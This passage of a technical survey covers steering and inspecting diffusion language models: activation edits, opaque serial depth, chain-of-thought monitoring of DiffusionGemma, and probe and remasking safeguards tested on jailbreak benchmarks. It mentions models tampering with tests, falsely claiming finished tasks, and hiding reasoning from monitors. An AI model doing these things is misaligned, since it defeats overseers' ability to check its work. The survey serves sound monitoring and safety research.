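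| Dream, negative sentiment | 0.52 / 7.8 | 0.515 / 7.95 |
| LLaDA, summary entailment | 0.43 / 25.1 | 0.404 / 25.51 |
| Dream, summary entailment | 0.47 / 25.0 | 0.470 / 26.12 |

The margins are small, and the scores in the last row are equal. But λ = 0.75 understates how well the method does on sentiment. At λ = 0.5, Dream scored 0.71, far above best-of-N, with almost the same fluency (a perplexity of 8.0). The two methods also ran at different temperatures, because best-of-N needs random variation and the commitment runs had none.

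Making an edit to the internal vectors stronger also raises the score and reduces fluency, but the team tested each edit at only one strength. It is therefore unclear whether commitment control works better than a stronger edit. Aigueperse and colleagues suggest training a small network to predict the contributions, which would remove most of the computation needed for scoring.

### Against autoregressive models at equal cost

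None of these studies shows that scoring a diffusion model's drafts works better than best-of-N or guided decoding on an autoregressive model of the same size, for ordinary text and equal computing time. The studies that match computing time compare only different ways of sampling a diffusion model. An autoregressive model may write better text to begin with, so a method that beats best-of-N on LLaDA could still do worse than best-of-N on an autoregressive model.

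Singhal and colleagues use a GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters as an autoregressive baseline, but they sampled only one unguided text from it per attempt. Its texts had a perplexity of 14.1, and 87.6% were grammatically acceptable. SSD-LM, a continuous diffusion model of the same size, reached 95.7% acceptability with four particles and a grammar scorer, at a perplexity of 17.4. Four particles at 500 steps each take 2,000 forward passes, while GPT-2 generates 50 tokens in 50 passes. With 2,000 passes, GPT-2 could have generated 40 texts, from which the best could be kept. Each GPT-2 pass also takes less compute, since it computes only one new token.

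Schiff and colleagues come closest to a fair test, because they also guided the autoregressive models and tuned the guidance strength for each method. Their experiments cover DNA and molecules but not prose, and they did not equalize running time across methods.

Sigma and DiffusionGemma would allow a better experiment, since each can generate text autoregressively or by diffusion with largely the same weights. Researchers could fix the scorer and the computing time, then compare best-of-N and prefix-guided decoding in the autoregressive mode with guided or resampled drafts in the diffusion mode. The result would probably depend on how rare the target property is. If 35% of a model's texts already have it, at least one of four samples will have it 82% of the time, and scoring partway through generation can improve little on that. For properties as rare as toxicity in MDLM, best-of-N is impractical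 with either kind of model, and the main competitor to guided diffusion is an autoregressive model with a classifier trained to score prefixes.

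## Editing internal activations during denoising

A network computes its predictions from the vectors inside its layers, so changing those vectors changes the text. Activation steering does this during generation without changing the weights. In its simplest form, it needs no scorer during generation and adds almost no compute to a forward pass. Several teams have shown that it works on diffusion models, but only one has compared it directly with steering an autoregressive model, and the conditions were not equal.

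### Adding a mean difference

At every position, each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running vector, known as the activation or hidden state. To steer a model towards negative sentiment, developers run it over a set of negative reviews and a set of positive ones. They average the activations at layer ℓ over each set and subtract one average from the other. During generation, they add a multiple of the result:

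$$v_\ell = \mu_\ell^{\text{target}} - \mu_\ell^{\text{source}}, \qquad h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha\, v_\ell$$

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (0.2, 1.0) for negative reviews and (0.6, 0.4) for positive ones. The steering vector is the negative average minus the positive one, or (−0.4, 0.6). With α = 0.5, adding the scaled vector changes an activation of (0.5, 0.5) to (0.3, 0.8). Averaging over thousands of reviews removes most of what is particular to one product or writer. If the two sets also differ in some other way, such as length, the vector includes that difference too.

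Setting the strength α too high pushes activations outside the range that occurred in training, and the text breaks down. Steering also works much better for some concepts than for others. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found that it tends to work well where the activations of the two sets are clearly separated.

### Activation transport

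A mean difference moves every activation by the same amount. Activation transport also adjusts how widely the activations spread, using the standard deviation σ of each set:

$$T(h) = \mu^{\text{target}} + \frac{\sigma^{\text{target}}}{\sigma^{\text{source}}}\,(h - \mu^{\text{source}}), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \beta\,\bigl(T(h) - h\bigr)$$

The formula applies to each number in the vector separately. If one number has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in the source set, and a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in the target set, a value of 0.8 maps to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. With β = 0.35, the edit moves the value 35% of the way from 0.8 to 0.3, which gives 0.625.

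Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) points out that when both sets of activations follow bell curves with the same spread, the best map shifts everything by the difference of the means. Mean-difference steering is therefore a special case of optimal transport. In *An Optimal Transport View of Activation Steering In Masked Diffusion Models*, Lek, Zhu and colleagues (2026) learn a transport map of this general kind for masked diffusion.

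### What changes when the model denoises

In an autoregressive model with a key-value cache, an edit can affect only the newest token and those after it. A masked model such as LLaDA recomputes the activations of the whole sequence at every step, so an edit can be made at any position, including those still masked. Bidirectional attention then spreads its effects to earlier and later positions. In the sentence about Ana's fishing, an edit at position 8 could change the word at position 5.

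Developers can also choose at which denoising steps to edit activations, and whether to edit them at all positions or only at masked ones. In block diffusion, they have fewer positions to choose from because only the current block is still being denoised.

The plain masked sampler carries only the tokens it keeps from one step to the next, so an edit affects later steps only through those tokens and does not build up inside the network. In DiffusionGemma, self-conditioning would also pass on the effect through the predicted probabilities, but none of the studies described here tested that model.

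Aigueperse and colleagues started from both kinds of edit in their work on commitment control. They built the vectors from 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative Amazon reviews and applied them in layers 9 to 24 of LLaDA's 32, and in the corresponding layers of Dream. For subjectivity, they sorted the reviews with a classifier instead. Each cell gives the average target score on 300 prompts, followed by perplexity.

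| Setting | No steering | Mean difference | Activation transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, negative sentiment | 0.35 / 9.5 | 0.50 / 8.9 | 0.51 / 9.2 |
| Dream, negative sentiment | 0.30 / 7.0 | 0.44 / 6.4 | 0.42 / 6.9 |
| LLaDA, subjectivity | 0.49 / 8.9 | 0.57 / 8.6 | 0.47 / 8.6 |

Both methods made the reviews more negative without raising perplexity, but transport did not make them more subjective. Each column reports one of many possible settings, and Aigueperse's team did not search for the best ones, so the table does not show which method is better. Adding commitment control to steering raised LLaDA's mean-difference score from 0.50 to 0.80 at a perplexity of 11.5.

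### Steering towards a reference text

A fixed vector pushes every text in the same direction at every step. Avrahami and Nachmani (2026), in *ILRR*, compute a new direction at each step from a reference text that already has the wanted quality:

1. Mask the reference at random to the same noise level as the text being generated.
2. Run the network on both texts in parallel.
3. At chosen layers, smooth each set of activations by averaging over about six neighbouring positions.
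4. Move the generated text's activations towards the reference, then let both passes continue.

With A for the smoothing, x for the generated text and y for the reference, the edit is

$$h_x \leftarrow h_x + \alpha\,\bigl[A(h_y) - A(h_x)\bigr]$$

At α = 1, this replaces the smoothed part of the activations with the reference's and keeps each position's deviation from the original smoothed part. The smoothing is meant to transfer the general tone without the exact words. With narrower smoothing windows, the model copied more four-word sequences from the reference, and perplexity rose.

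Avrahami and Nachmani generated 50-token continuations of neutral openings such as "The pizza" and counted how many a classifier labelled positive. They compared their method with published results for best-of-N and for Feynman–Kac steering, which resamples several drafts by score.

| Model | Best-of-N | Feynman–Kac steering | ILRR, weakest setting | ILRR, strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
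| MDLM | 36.7% | 37.4% | 43.4% | 65.2% |
| LLaDA | 48.2% | 69.4% | 97.7% | 100.0% |

On LLaDA, ILRR used about half as much computation as the other methods, but it also had much more information. It received whole texts that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written to show the target quality, while the other methods received only a classifier's score. The comparison does not include a natural baseline, which would be to put the same reference text in the prompt.

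It also reports accuracy without fluency, but in a separate test on LLaDA, GPT-4o rated the steered text 4.2 out of 5 for fluency. The loss of fluency was much clearer in 512-token texts from MDLM, where the team stretched a reference of about 60 tokens over the whole output. Steering at constant strength made 72.0% of these texts positive, with a perplexity of 142.4. Varying the strength in waves along the text lowered perplexity to 82.3, but only 50.0% were positive.

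The reference has to be coherent. Shuffling it in ten-word chunks barely mattered (96.0% positive, against 97.3% for the original), but shuffling all its words lowered the figure to 61.3%. A reference that changed from positive to negative halfway through gave 46.7%.

A small set of references can serve many prompts. With five references per topic, GPT-4o-mini rated 89.0% of LLaDA's continuations as clearly about science and 97.5% as clearly about space. Using twenty harmless references cut the share of toxic continuations of provocative prompts from 40.9% to 8.0%, compared with 13.2% for best-of-4. Editing activations can also affect safety behaviour more generally.

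### Sparse autoencoders and single features

The two sets of texts behind a mean difference define a concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for concepts in the activations themselves. It is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation x from a few directions chosen out of a large dictionary:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_E\,x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D\, f + b_D$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and W and b are learned weights. The vector f has one entry per dictionary direction, or feature. Training allows only a few entries to be above zero at once, which encourages each feature to stand for one recognisable thing. Researchers name a feature by showing a language model the passages where that feature is most active and asking what the passages have in common.

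In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with about 16,000 features on Dream, LLaDA and two autoregressive models. One feature in Dream responded to mentions of the Internet of Things, and another to the letters "ht". Some feature descriptions were poor. For example, the description of a feature that supposedly detected the letter "e" predicted its activity correctly in only 29% of test passages.

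To steer with feature j, they add its dictionary direction d_j, scaled by a strength α and a scale m_j for how active the feature normally gets:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, m_j\, d_j$$

In Dream they did this at all positions on each of 30 denoising steps, and in LLaDA only at positions that were still masked. They continued neutral openings such as "I once heard that" for 30 tokens and measured how much more strongly the concept appeared. They combined this gain with the change in perplexity:

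$$\text{score} = \text{concept gain} - 0.3 \times \text{relative rise in perplexity}$$

The table compares Dream with Qwen2.5-7B, the autoregressive model whose weights Dream started from. The Dream figures are for autoencoders trained on masked positions.

| Layer | Qwen: concept gain | Qwen: perplexity | Qwen: score | Dream: concept gain | Dream: perplexity | Dream: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
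| 1 | 0.16 | +39% | 0.04 | 0.14 | +11% | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.18 | +35% | 0.08 | 0.17 | +12% | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.22 | +26% | 0.14 | 0.22 | +37% | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.28 | +43% | 0.15 | 0.35 | +35% | 0.24 |
| 27 | 0.03 | +19% | −0.02 | 0.29 | −1% | 0.29 |

Up to layer 14, steering produces nearly the same concept gains in both models, and Dream leads mostly because its text stays more fluent. The gap is largest at layer 27, where steering hardly affects Qwen. Wang and colleagues describe Dream's advantage in deep layers as typically two- to tenfold, but much of that comes from comparing the models at a layer where steering Qwen fails. At each model's best layer in the table, Dream scores 0.29 and Qwen scores 0.15.

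In trial runs, the team also steered only the 5, 10 or 15 positions where the feature was most active. Steering 5 positions with a feature for audio terms produced a couple of related words, while steering 15 produced a passage full of them. With 10 denoising steps instead of 30, a feature for limits and bounds made the model repeat the idea many times, while with 50 steps the idea appeared only briefly. These are single examples, so they illustrate the settings but don't measure their effect.

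### Which steps matter

Early edits can be expected to matter most in a masked model, because every later prediction has to fit the tokens they influence. If a sampler fills 60 positions, one per step, an edit during the last 15 steps can change only the 15 tokens still masked, and the 45 already in place limit what those can be.

The results for LLaDA fit this argument. Avrahami and Nachmani restricted their edits to different stages of denoising and found that steering towards positive sentiment had some effect both early and late, but the effect was clearly stronger early.

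Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, studied when sentiment, topic and formality form during generation. They trained sparse autoencoders on MDLM, LLaDA, Dream and SEDD (a small diffusion model with a different training loss). They picked out features that distinguish positive from negative reviews, sport from business news, and formal from informal writing, then recorded how active these features became as the models generated text.

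In MDLM, topic features reached half their growth after 2% of the denoising steps, and sentiment features after 23%. In LLaDA, about 72% of the growth in sentiment features came in the first eighth of the process, while the growth in topic and style features was more spread out. In Dream, all the growth came in the final quarter, and Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because Dream was initialized with weights from an autoregressive model.

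They used these profiles to decide when to steer. Let s_t be the effect of a small edit at step t and c_t its cost in damage to the text. The effect grows in proportion to the strength α_t, but the cost grows with its square, so doubling the strength at one step quadruples the damage there. The best schedule therefore spreads the edit with α_t proportional to s_t/c_t. Compared with a constant strength of the same total cost, it increases the effect by a factor of

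$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sum_t s_t}\,\sqrt{\Bigl(\sum_t c_t\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_t \frac{s_t^{2}}{c_t}\Bigr)}$$

If c_t is the same in all eight stages, the factor is 1 when a quality responds equally in every stage and √8, or about 2.8, when it responds in only one. Nobody can observe s_t and c_t directly, so Zhou and colleagues use the growth of the features instead. Their adaptive schedule applies full strength at the stage with the most growth and proportionally less at the others.

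Each method was tested at 20 strengths. The results use the strength with the highest target score among those that met limits on perplexity and fluency loss. The table averages scores across sentiment, topic and style. Each cell shows a classifier's confidence that the text has the target quality, then a language model's fluency rating from 1 to 5.

| Model | Unsteered | Features, constant | Features, adaptive | Mean difference | Instruction in the prompt |
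|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 34.2% / 2.32 | 89.5% / 2.06 | 89.1% / 2.15 | 69.9% / 1.34 | – |
| SEDD | 33.4% / 2.23 | 97.7% / 2.00 | 89.1% / 2.17 | 97.1% / 2.12 | – |
| LLaDA | 35.1% / 3.56 | 95.0% / 2.56 | 84.8% / 2.97 | 52.8% / 3.41 | 63.6% / 3.15 |
| Dream | 30.8% / 3.75 | 99.5% / 2.05 | 98.8% / 2.21 | 95.5% / 2.96 | 54.1% / 3.57 |

Strong steering made both large models considerably less fluent. The adaptive schedule reduced this loss, in some cases by steering less strongly. When Zhou and colleagues matched the two schedules on target score, the adaptive one gave better text in 82.2% of comparisons. On Dream, however, steering with the mean difference was nearly as effective as steering with the features and left the text much more fluent. Steering several qualities at once also worked poorly on Dream, where fluency fell to 1.34 under the adaptive schedule.

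The adaptive schedule steered Dream only in the last quarter of denoising, yet the target score reached 98.8%, so early edits are not always necessary. The best time to intervene seems to depend on the model, perhaps on how its training began.

Varying the steering strength over time can also help autoregressive models. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) reports that constant steering with autoencoder features often causes repetition in these models, and that gradually reducing the strength helps.

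### Which layers matter

Most of the evidence suggests that steering works best in the middle and later layers. Avrahami and Nachmani found that steering LLaDA's early layers had a consistently weaker effect, and that steering two later layers usually worked better than steering one. When they plotted the activations of positive and negative texts, the two groups overlapped at layer 6 and separated at layer 20.

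Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Clocks*, found another reason by editing a different kind of signal. LLaDA and Dream receive no explicit information about how far denoising has progressed, but their activations reflect it. Rulli's team averaged the activations at each stage and then, during generation, subtracted the average for the current stage t and added the one for another stage t′:

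$$h \leftarrow h - \mu_t + \mu_{t'}$$

Moving the signal towards a later stage raised the models' confidence, and moving it towards an earlier stage lowered it. Random edits of the same size had no consistent effect. The effects were strongest near the end of the network, at layer 29 of LLaDA and layer 25 of Dream. After an edit at layer 6, the later layers largely restored the original signal, except when the target stage was extreme.

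This kind of edit could also speed up generation, since many samplers accept tokens by confidence. The sampler would accept more tokens per step without any better evidence for those tokens.

### Comparison with autoregressive models

These studies show that diffusion models can be steered, but not that they are easier to steer than autoregressive models. The only direct comparison, by Wang and colleagues, favours diffusion but does not control for several differences.

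One difference is the amount of editing. Dream received the edit at 30 output positions in each of 30 steps, or 900 times in total, while an autoregressive model with a cache computes each new position once. The edit strengths may have differed too. Wang and colleagues describe the range as matched, but they list 2.0 for Qwen and values up to 3.0 for Dream.

Another problem is that each model had its own autoencoder, so the comparison did not use the same features, and Bhattarai and Alhanai's results suggest that the choice of concept can matter a great deal. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that when researchers label autoencoder features using annotated datasets, the features steer autoregressive models much better than earlier work had found, though still not quite as well as prompting. Better labels might therefore raise Qwen's scores, and perhaps Dream's.

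Perplexity is also a doubtful measure of fluency. Zhou and colleagues found that heavily steered text from LLaDA could have very low perplexity because it repeated itself, so they switched to a language model's ratings. Wang and colleagues, however, used a score that improves as perplexity falls.

Dream and Qwen2.5 would still make a good pair for a fairer test, because Dream was initialized from Qwen2.5's weights. Researchers could steer both models towards the same few qualities, search for the best layer and steering strength in each, and compare the target scores at equal fluency. They would also need to count Dream's extra forward passes, because each one is another chance to apply the edit.

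## What the intermediate states reveal

Developers read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, because it can show errors and misconduct that don't appear in the answer. For example, a coding model that passes its tests by tampering with them may deliver a program that looks fine, while its reasoning contains the plan to cheat. Developers can also use a monitor, a second model that checks the reasoning for such signs. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) cites evidence that monitors do much better when they can read the reasoning. Reading the reasoning only works if the parts that matter appear in the text.

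Diffusion could weaken that link in two ways. Tokens change between denoising steps, so the final text may lack a token that the model relied on at an earlier step. DiffusionGemma also passes self-conditioning vectors from one step to the next, and nobody can directly read these weighted blends of token embeddings. But a diffusion model also gives observers a full draft at every step, which an autoregressive model never does.

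Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish variable transparency from algorithmic transparency. A model has variable transparency if people can understand each intermediate state, and algorithmic transparency if they can use those states to work out how it reached its answer. The evidence that DiffusionGemma has variable transparency is fairly good, but the evidence on its algorithmic transparency comes from a handful of examples.

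### How much computation can stay hidden

An autoregressive model that needs a longer chain of operations than one forward pass allows has to write an intermediate result as a token and read it back in the next pass. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this argument into a measure. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation that a model can carry out without passing through something people can read. The calculation has three steps:

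1. Write out the whole process of generation, including every forward pass, as a network of simple operations. Each operation combines two numbers or transforms one.
2. Mark the points where the information takes a readable form, such as output tokens.
3. Find the longest path through the network that does not cross a marked point.

Adding four numbers has a depth of 2, because a computer can add the two pairs at the same time and then add the results. Adding n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up. Many different networks can compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest network of reasonable size. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest one for a real model, so the published figures are upper bounds.

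Every token that an autoregressive model writes is readable, so its longest hidden path is a single forward pass. DiffusionGemma's depth depends on whether people can read what passes between steps. If they can, the longest hidden path covers one denoising step. If they cannot, it runs through all the steps of a canvas, up to 48. Engels and colleagues calculated both cases for a context of 256,000 tokens:

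| Model | Opaque serial depth (upper bound) | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, autoregressive | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last row is a worst case because DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which would put its depth at roughly 7 to 10 times that of Gemma 4. The ratios are also inexact because the software that computes the bounds counts a sorting operation in mixture-of-experts models that adds no real depth. The larger Gemma 4 31B, which does not use experts, has a bound of only 13,750.

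Researchers disagree about what makes an intermediate state readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two tests: whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning by looking at the state, and whether training pushed the state to resemble human writing. They note that the tokens a text diffusion model produces at each step could count as readable.

In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter rule. It excludes any design that feeds a sum of several token embeddings back into the model, because such an input never appears in pre-training and has no counterpart in natural language. DiffusionGemma's self-conditioning vector is a probability-weighted sum of token embeddings, so the rule seems to assign DiffusionGemma the higher figure, regardless of what tests on the trained model show. For scale, Sheffield and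 colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the computational depth of the company's frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

The strict rule is useful because a developer can apply it before training begins, using only the design and the training plan. Engels and colleagues instead examined a finished model, and their result could change with further training. They warn, for example, that a lot of reinforcement learning on outcomes might make the vectors much harder to read.

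Depth measures how much hidden computation a model could do, which may be more than it does. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) studied models that run the same layers several times before writing a token, which also adds hidden computation. More loops made the reasoning harder to monitor on some tasks in stress tests, but looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

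### Reducing the vectors to a short list of tokens

To test whether people could read DiffusionGemma's intermediate states, Engels and colleagues removed most of the information from the self-conditioning vectors and measured whether the model got worse. At each position, they kept the probabilities of the most likely tokens, spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, and built the vector from the result.

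Suppose the network gives "bank" 0.55, "deck" 0.30 and "edge" 0.10, with the remaining 0.05 spread over thousands of other words. With a cutoff of 0.03, these three words keep their probabilities. The other 0.05 contributes almost the same small vector whichever words it came from, so the next step receives almost no information about them.

The team limited the tokens kept at each position either by number or by probability. They tested the model on programming problems, competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, with its thinking mode on. Keeping the 8 most likely tokens at each position was enough to match the unmodified model, as was keeping every token with a probability above 0.03. Tighter limits tended to lower the scores.

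On average, then, the model needs to pass on only its canvas and a short list of candidate words for each position. If people can understand those words, the figure of 1.1 applies. However, the simplified vector still contains the exact probabilities of the words it keeps, which could in principle carry information that a list of words does not. The result is also only an average, and Engels and colleagues leave open whether the restriction breaks the model on particular problems.

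They next checked what the surviving tokens were. The model answered 800 user prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, with up to 1,024 tokens each. It ran all 48 steps on every canvas. The team sorted each surviving token into the first category that fitted:

1. the token that ended up at that position
2. a token that ended up within ten positions of it
3. a token similar in meaning to the final one, defined as one of the 50 nearest in the embedding table
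4. a token similar in meaning to a final token within ten positions
5. anything else, which they treated as uninterpretable

With the 0.03 cutoff, more than 85% of tokens fell into the first four categories even in the earliest steps, so most of what passes between steps is guesses about the words the model is about to write. With the eight most likely tokens, many fell into the last category, especially late in the process, when the model is nearly certain of one token and the other seven are close to noise. Engels and colleagues still count the tokens in this category as a concern because they cannot rule out that such tokens carry hidden reasoning.

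Common words fit the categories too easily, because a comma or "the" will match something within ten positions in almost any passage, whatever role it played in the draft. A match also doesn't prove that a token was only a guess. A model could write a number as a calculation step and later replace it, and the number would still look like the others around it.

### Monitoring the finished text

The token tests concern what people could read if they saved every step. In practice, most monitors would see only the finished text, so Engels and colleagues also tested how much a monitor can learn from that. They used a public set of tests by Guan and colleagues, which come in three types:

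- Some add something to the question, such as a hint at the answer. If the hint changes what the model answers, the monitor has to detect its influence.
- Others pose problems that require a known theorem, and the monitor has to find evidence that the model used it.
- One asks about a chart after removing the image, to see whether the model falsely claims to have completed the task and whether the monitor notices.

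The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of clean cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of clean ones scores 0.72. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 had similar scores.

The comparison covers only six of the twelve datasets. Engels and colleagues dropped five because at least one model barely responded to the change in the question, and the chart test because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on it. The results therefore provide little evidence about catching a model that lies about its work.

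DiffusionGemma also wrote shorter reasoning than Gemma 4 on every dataset, and neither model has a setting to equalise the length. Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so the difference probably put DiffusionGemma at a disadvantage. But if DiffusionGemma writes less because it solves more of the problem between steps, the shorter reasoning is part of what the test should measure. A simpler explanation is its reinforcement learning stage, which cut its answers to about half their earlier length.

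Most of these responses also spanned many canvases, and reasoning passes from one canvas to the next as ordinary text, just as in an autoregressive model. Nobody has yet measured how well a monitor works when all the reasoning fits within a single 256-token canvas, where diffusion could obscure the most reasoning.

### What the drafts showed

Engels and colleagues then built a viewer that displays the most likely tokens at each position and step of an individual generation. They found several patterns that an autoregressive model cannot produce.

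**Length.** They asked for an explanation of photosynthesis in two sentences. After one step, the model was almost certain that every position beyond about 55 would be padding, although it had not yet settled the words. The finished answer had 50 tokens. If p_i is the probability that position i holds padding, counting positions from zero, the expected length is

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \sum_i (1 - p_i)$$

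For a canvas of five positions with padding probabilities of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.7 and 1, the estimated length is 1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0 = 3.1 tokens. Across requests for different numbers of sentences, the estimate after one step closely followed the final length, and by the third step it was almost exact. The drafts show the planned length earlier than the text would, but anyone can also find the length by counting the words in the final text.

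**A corrected answer.** Another prompt asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer first and the reasoning after it. By step 4 the model's leading answer was 9. Over the next three steps it worked out the square roots of 400 and 800 later in the text, and the answer changed to 8. Engels and colleagues count 9 as wrong, although it is correct if the range includes 400, which is 20 squared. The finished text contains the reasoning for 8, but it doesn't show that the leading answer was first 9 or that it changed only once the model had worked through the reasoning.

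The model does not always correct itself. Sometimes it assigns high probability to an early answer before it has finished the reasoning, and the tokens around that answer then make it hard to change. This often happens when the new answer would have a different number of tokens, because everything after it would have to shift.

One step before it favoured 9, the model split its probability between a one-digit and a two-digit answer, with 12 the most likely two-digit number. Because a two-digit answer takes up one more position, the model also gave about equal probability to two versions of the rest of the sentence, one position apart. By the next step, it had shifted most of the probability to the one-digit version. A simpler case occurred when the model wrote a function for checking brackets. It spread the probability of the word "bracket" over many neighbouring positions before concentrating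 it on one.

Reading only the top token at each position could produce a sentence that matches neither version, like "New Angeles". The final text contains no trace of the discarded version. Here the two versions differed mainly in spacing and in a provisional number. Engels and colleagues suspect that the model may sometimes hold two sentences with very different meanings, but they found no convincing example.

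When asked for a Python function that finds a particular stretch of a list, the model first wrote the function name and the markers around the code. It then filled in the main loop, and only afterwards the variables and comments above the loop. The model showed this pattern on many coding prompts. The finished program does not show the order in which the model wrote it.

If a diffusion model settles on an answer in the first step and forms its explanation over the next ten, it probably did not reach the answer through that explanation. Readers cannot make this check on an autoregressive model's output when the answer comes first, because the model always generates words in the order they appear. Engels and colleagues propose measuring how often models produce such after-the-fact explanations.

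The clearest case of reasoning missing from the final text came from a sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, as in the Fibonacci numbers. The prompt told the model to write "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units position. In the ordinary Fibonacci sequence, for example, 13 would become "1Gold", but the model would still need the 3 to compute the next term, 8 + 13 = 21. DiffusionGemma sometimes solved the task by writing the 3, using it to work out the later terms, and then replacing it with "Gold" once those terms had settled.

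This is the only case here where the final text lacks a step that later text relied on. The method did not always work, since "Gold" sometimes remained the second or third choice. An autoregressive model could also do this calculation unseen inside its layers, though Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at it without written reasoning. DiffusionGemma's hidden step was at least a readable token, so anyone who had saved the drafts could have found it.

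Saving the drafts gives a monitor much more text to read. For a 2,000-token answer at 12 steps per canvas, recording only the top token at every position produces 96 drafts, or about 24,600 tokens. Engels and colleagues suggest leaving out repeated tokens and tokens close to the final ones. They have not tested whether the drafts help a monitor, and they did not run a monitor in a live service. All the case studies are single examples or small groups of prompts, so they show what the model can do but not how often it does it.

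### Checks between denoising steps

Developers who can read the intermediate states can also act on them before the user sees any text. The simplest safeguard is to hold back each canvas until it passes a check. DiffusionGemma averages about 1,500 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100 chip, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, so a full canvas takes about 0.17 seconds. An autoregressive system can also hold back a passage, check it and write it again. Diffusion lets developers intervene before the passage is finished, and change a few words in the middle without discarding what follows.

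Any check has to be quick. At 12 steps per canvas, each step takes about 14 milliseconds, so adding a check of the same length to every step would double the running time. Most published designs therefore use probes, which are very small classifiers that read activations the network has already computed.

*D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to detect harmful requests while a masked diffusion model is answering them. A simple probe classifies the averaged activations at every step. The system counts "hesitation" steps, where the probe's output is close to the line between harmful and harmless. If there are few, the system uses the simple probe's majority classification. If there are many, it runs a larger probe on the stretch of steps where the hesitation occurred.

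They tested the monitor on two sets of labelled prompts with the fine-tuned LLaDA. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the harmful and harmless classes. For the harmful class, F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

| Monitor | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple probe, last step only | 86.6 | 76.0 |
| Simple probe, majority of all steps | 87.6 | 76.6 |
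| Larger probe, last step only | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| D²-Monitor | 89.5 | 90.3 |

Reading every step improved the simple probe by only about one point. Most of the gain on ToxicChat came from the larger probe, and using hesitation to decide when and where to apply it added about three points. Every probe scored much lower on unfamiliar data, though D²-Monitor stayed 2.7 to 4.3 points ahead of the best rival probe. After training on WildGuardMix, D²-Monitor scored between 71.6 and 75.3 on ToxicChat, depending on the model and the version of the larger probe. Llama Guard, a one-billion-parameter language model built by Meta for this purpose, scored 80.4 after the same training. D²-Monitor also needs the whole run before it reaches a verdict. It can withhold an answer from the user, but it does not interrupt generation or change the text.

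A masked model can remask a bad passage and fill it in again. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) tests this with 128-token answers generated in blocks of 32. The system steers the activations at masked positions towards refusal, and steers more strongly when the current draft looks more dangerous. After the first block, a probe with about 4,000 parameters estimates whether the answer is unsafe. If so, the system remasks the block along with 80% of the user's prompt, and the model refills both under steering.

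The test prompts were written to get around a model's safety training. The table shows the share of answers that two judge models rated harmful, averaged over three kinds of prompt.

| Test set | LLaDA, no safeguard | LLaDA, with safeguard | Dream, no safeguard | Dream, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 41.4% | 22.7% | 18.5% | 17.3% |
| HarmBench | 50.4% | 24.9% | 21.3% | 19.3% |
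| StrongReject | 47.5% | 25.6% | 21.0% | 18.5% |

The safeguard roughly halved harmful answers from LLaDA but barely changed Dream. Adding a safety reminder to the prompt worked better on Dream, with harmful answer rates of 14.7% to 17.4%, but made LLaDA worse. The safeguard left mathematics scores nearly unchanged, apart from a drop on GSM8K for LLaDA.

Lee and colleagues also removed one part of the system at a time, using the kind of prompt that LLaDA resisted least. Without any safeguard, 85.5% of the answers were harmful, and the full system lowered this to 63.4%. Masking the answer but leaving the prompt intact lowered it only to 82.0%, presumably because the model still received the same request. Most of the benefit depended on hiding much of the prompt, so the model may end up answering a somewhat different question.

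Checking earlier also lowered the share of harmful answers, from 76% when the check came at the end of generation to 59.3% when it came a quarter of the way through. Checking after every block instead of once lowered it further, to 52.6%, but raised the extra computation from 19.5% to 39.4%. Denoising alone rarely corrected tokens that looked risky. Among answers that turned out harmful, 80% of the tokens that looked risky when the sampler accepted them still looked risky 32 steps later.

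**Changing the predictions.** A third approach corrects the network's probabilities at each step. Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, begin with 500 to 1,000 examples of unsafe text. At each early step, their method compares the draft with these examples and estimates which tokens an unsafe text would have at each position. It then moves the model's prediction p away from this estimate u:

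$$p_{\text{safe}} = p + \beta\,(p - u)$$

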